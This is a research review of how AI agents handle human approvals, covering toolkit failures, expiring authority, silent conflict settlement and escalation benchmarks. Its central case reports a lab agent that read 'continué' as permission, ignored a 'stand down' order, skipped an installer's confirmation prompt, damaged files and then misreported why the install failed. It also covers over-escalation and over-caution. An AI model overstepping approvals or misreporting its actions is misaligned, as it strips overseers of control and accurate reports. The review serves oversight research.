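| Software | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI, an agent toolkit | The run resumes after a pause for approval | 336 of 672 approved actions never happened |
| Google's Agent Development Kit | The software receives two approvals together | Only one of the two actions happened, in all three tasks tested with each model |
| n8n, a tool for building workflows | A person rejects an action | 4 of 59 public workflows carried it out anyway |

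CrewAI recorded the approvals but, in some workflows with parallel or branching steps, didn't put the approved step back on its list of work. Half of the 672 runs failed at first, and all of them completed after this was fixed. That failure rate doesn't describe CrewAI in general, because the runs repeat 42 cases in situations the researchers chose.

With Google's kit, the agent carried out both actions if the approvals arrived one after the other or as separate replies. A company that collects its departments' answers and returns them to the agent in one batch should check that the agent carries out every approved action. The approval log alone wouldn't reveal a missing action, because it would correctly show two approvals.

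Three of the four faulty n8n workflows never checked whether the reviewer had said yes or no. After a rejection, they still sent a customer a reply, queued a video for production and published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection route but then recorded the status as "Approved". All four contained an approval step, so an inspector who checked only that the step existed would have passed them.

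### Approvals that expire during the work

An agent can also act on an approval that no longer applies. Deng and colleagues tested this with simulated bank transfers in Agno, another agent toolkit. In four cases, a customer approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another authorised payment then used up money needed for the reserve, but the software still made all four transfers with each of the three models. In four more cases, the customer withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one, but the software carried out the old transfer before the agent processed the new message.

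Agents are less likely to exceed their permissions if they can learn of a change before they act. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes tests in which a service changed owner during a task. Without notice of the change, every model usually finished the task by taking an action it was no longer permitted to take. With a notice, the GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet models each did so at most once, and Gemma's total fell from 34 to 10. When GPT instead had a tool for checking its current authority, it used the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to two.

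Some agents act too fast for a notice to help. Qwen still made 15 unauthorised completions, and in 12 of them it had sent the final action together with the preparatory steps. A check immediately before the irreversible action, like the one Bindschaedler and colleagues propose, would stop these too.

Approvals have more time to go wrong in longer tasks. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) adapts 50 tasks from a payments company's procedures. An approval counts only if it covers the actual operation and its terms, comes from someone authorised to give it, and precedes the action. The test also checks conditions throughout the work. If an account holds $60 and must always keep at least $20, an agent that pays out all $60 fails, even if a refund later restores the balance.

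Claude Opus 5 completed 64.0% of its runs without breaking a rule. GPT-6 Sol completed 61.3%, but succeeded in all three attempts on only 40% of the tasks. These scores count every kind of failure, such as missed deadlines and outdated policies, so they don't measure how often an approval was the problem. Still, they suggest that near-perfect results on short approval tasks won't carry over to a purchase that takes weeks.

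### Noticing that a person has to decide

At a university laboratory, an AI agent treated one ambiguous word as permission to override a refusal. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs the incident from the system's logs. The agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had recommended installing a software tool. A second AI agent with an oversight role objected, and the lead researcher agreed to wait. The overseeing agent told the first agent to "stand down", and the first agent acknowledged the instruction.

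Six hours later, the researcher forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked for the day's insights. The agent presented the tool as the solution to the laboratory's technical problems. The researcher replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent answered that it would install the tool "with your approval" and began installing it in the same turn.

When the installer prompted for confirmation, the agent reran it with an option that skips the prompt. This added 107 components and overwrote the register of the laboratory's own 17 components. The agent then installed a package for the whole machine and tried an administrator command, which the computer's permissions blocked. The researcher noticed about 12 minutes after forwarding the thread and told the agent to stop, which it did.

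The overseeing agent found and removed the machine-wide package the next day, but it missed the 107 components and the damaged register. A fuller review found them three days after the incident. Meanwhile, the first agent had reported that the installation failed because another program was missing, and did not say that nobody had authorised it.

The laboratory had given the agent unrestricted access to the command line and conflicting guidelines, under which it was to ask first about anything uncertain but also be resourceful before asking. The refusal was only a message, so no software enforced it. One case can't establish how common such behaviour is or whether the forwarded thread caused it, and Cuadros ran the system that the report describes. The overseers also didn't disagree with each other. The researcher was entitled to reverse the earlier decision, but the agent should have asked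 whether "continué" did so.

Models differ widely in how often they obey a standing prohibition. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tests cases where a written procedure requires an irreversible action that a user's saved instruction forbids. Among runs with a clear choice, GPT-OSS-20B followed the procedure 28% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B followed it 97%.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether agents hold back when an approval is invalid. The agents could request a protected action such as a reimbursement, choose a safer step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. With invalid approvals, Claude Sonnet 5 never requested the protected action, while GPT-5.4 requested it in 0.8% of trials, Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1% and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%.

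After the tool's fixed check had refused 257 requests, the agents received an up-to-date record of the facts and chose a safe next step every time. This is encouraging, though the agents didn't have to find the facts themselves. In a separate experiment with a rule requiring two signatures out of three, Claude was too cautious, requesting the protected action in only 0.8% of the cases where it was justified. The tasks were synthetic and not every model took part in every experiment, so the figures are better for comparing kinds of failure than for ranking models.

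### Settling a conflict without mentioning it

A model may recognise a conflict and still not report it. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles with equal authority, such as a buyer who wants the lowest price and a seller who wants the highest. When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of their answers. On ordinary tasks, only 22% of their answers stated that the roles conflicted, and 42% didn't mention any tension.

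The models followed one role and dropped the other in 45% of their answers. They refused or asked which role to follow in just 2%. Even the compromises were often lopsided. In the buyer and seller task, 62% of them leaned towards the buyer, but a manager reading one might think the agent had balanced both sides.

Lee and colleagues tested roles in a prompt rather than people with authority. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, comes closer with three more capable models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Two people rate five options, and the model has to recommend one for both. In one example, the ratings are:

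| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| The other person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total rating, but option D is best for whichever person likes the choice less. The ratings don't determine whether the total or the less satisfied person matters more. When nobody told the models who should decide that, they recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of cases like this. In Du's separate check, repeating an identical prompt changed the choice in 8% to 20% of cases, so the models weren't applying a settled rule of their own.

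When the user told the models not to decide the trade-off and to ask if reasonable methods disagreed, they chose an option in only one of 3,600 responses. In nearly all the others, they explained what each method would recommend and asked which to use. Under the same instruction, they usually still recommended an option when it was both people's favourite. GPT did so every time, Claude in 98.5% of cases and Qwen in 82.8%.

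A company could therefore get much better behaviour by telling its agent in advance not to settle disagreements between departments. But Du's instruction described exactly when the models should ask, so the result is evidence that they can follow such a rule, not that they would stop without one. Recommending an option is also different from spending $180,000 when three approvals conflict.

### The missing test

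No published experiment appears to test whether an agent escalates when human overseers of equal rank, each with final authority over a different subject, give approvals it can't combine. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants whose work affects several people, lists resolving conflicts among principals as future work.

Existing tests of escalation focus on how likely the agent is to be right. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), much as in learning to defer, an agent should hand a decision to a person when its chance of being right falls below a threshold that depends on the costs of a mistake and of human time. This doesn't cover the cooling units example, where the agent can be certain about every term of the contract and still need a manager's approval.

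Disagreement among advisers affects how often models escalate. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tested eight older models on 2,400 requests based on accident reports and similar records. The models had to comply with, refuse or escalate each request. Working alone, they escalated 3.79% of the requests they should have settled themselves. When three AI specialists advised a final model, that figure rose to 28.27%, and overall accuracy fell from 59.1% to 55.5%. With some models, one specialist could outweigh the other two. Part of the increase is probably due to all three specialists looking for reasons not to comply. None of the specialists had authority over the decision.

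A company can build the missing test for its own agent. It could prepare some orders with conflicting approvals and others with compatible ones, because an agent that escalated every order would score perfectly on a test made only of conflicts. For each order, the company would record whether the agent broke a condition, whether it escalated unnecessarily, and whether its message to the manager listed every condition. Some conflicts should involve three approvals that conflict only when all three are combined, like those for the cooling units.

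Real department heads should write at least some of the replies in these tests. In Muses-Bench, a language model plays the people who attend the meetings, and Yang and colleagues found that success depends partly on how the researchers simulate them. Human raters judged a sample of 60 meeting and access-control cases to be plausible, but the cases may still be tidier than real office exchanges. A script that labels each reply as an approval or a rejection would never produce a reply like "continué".
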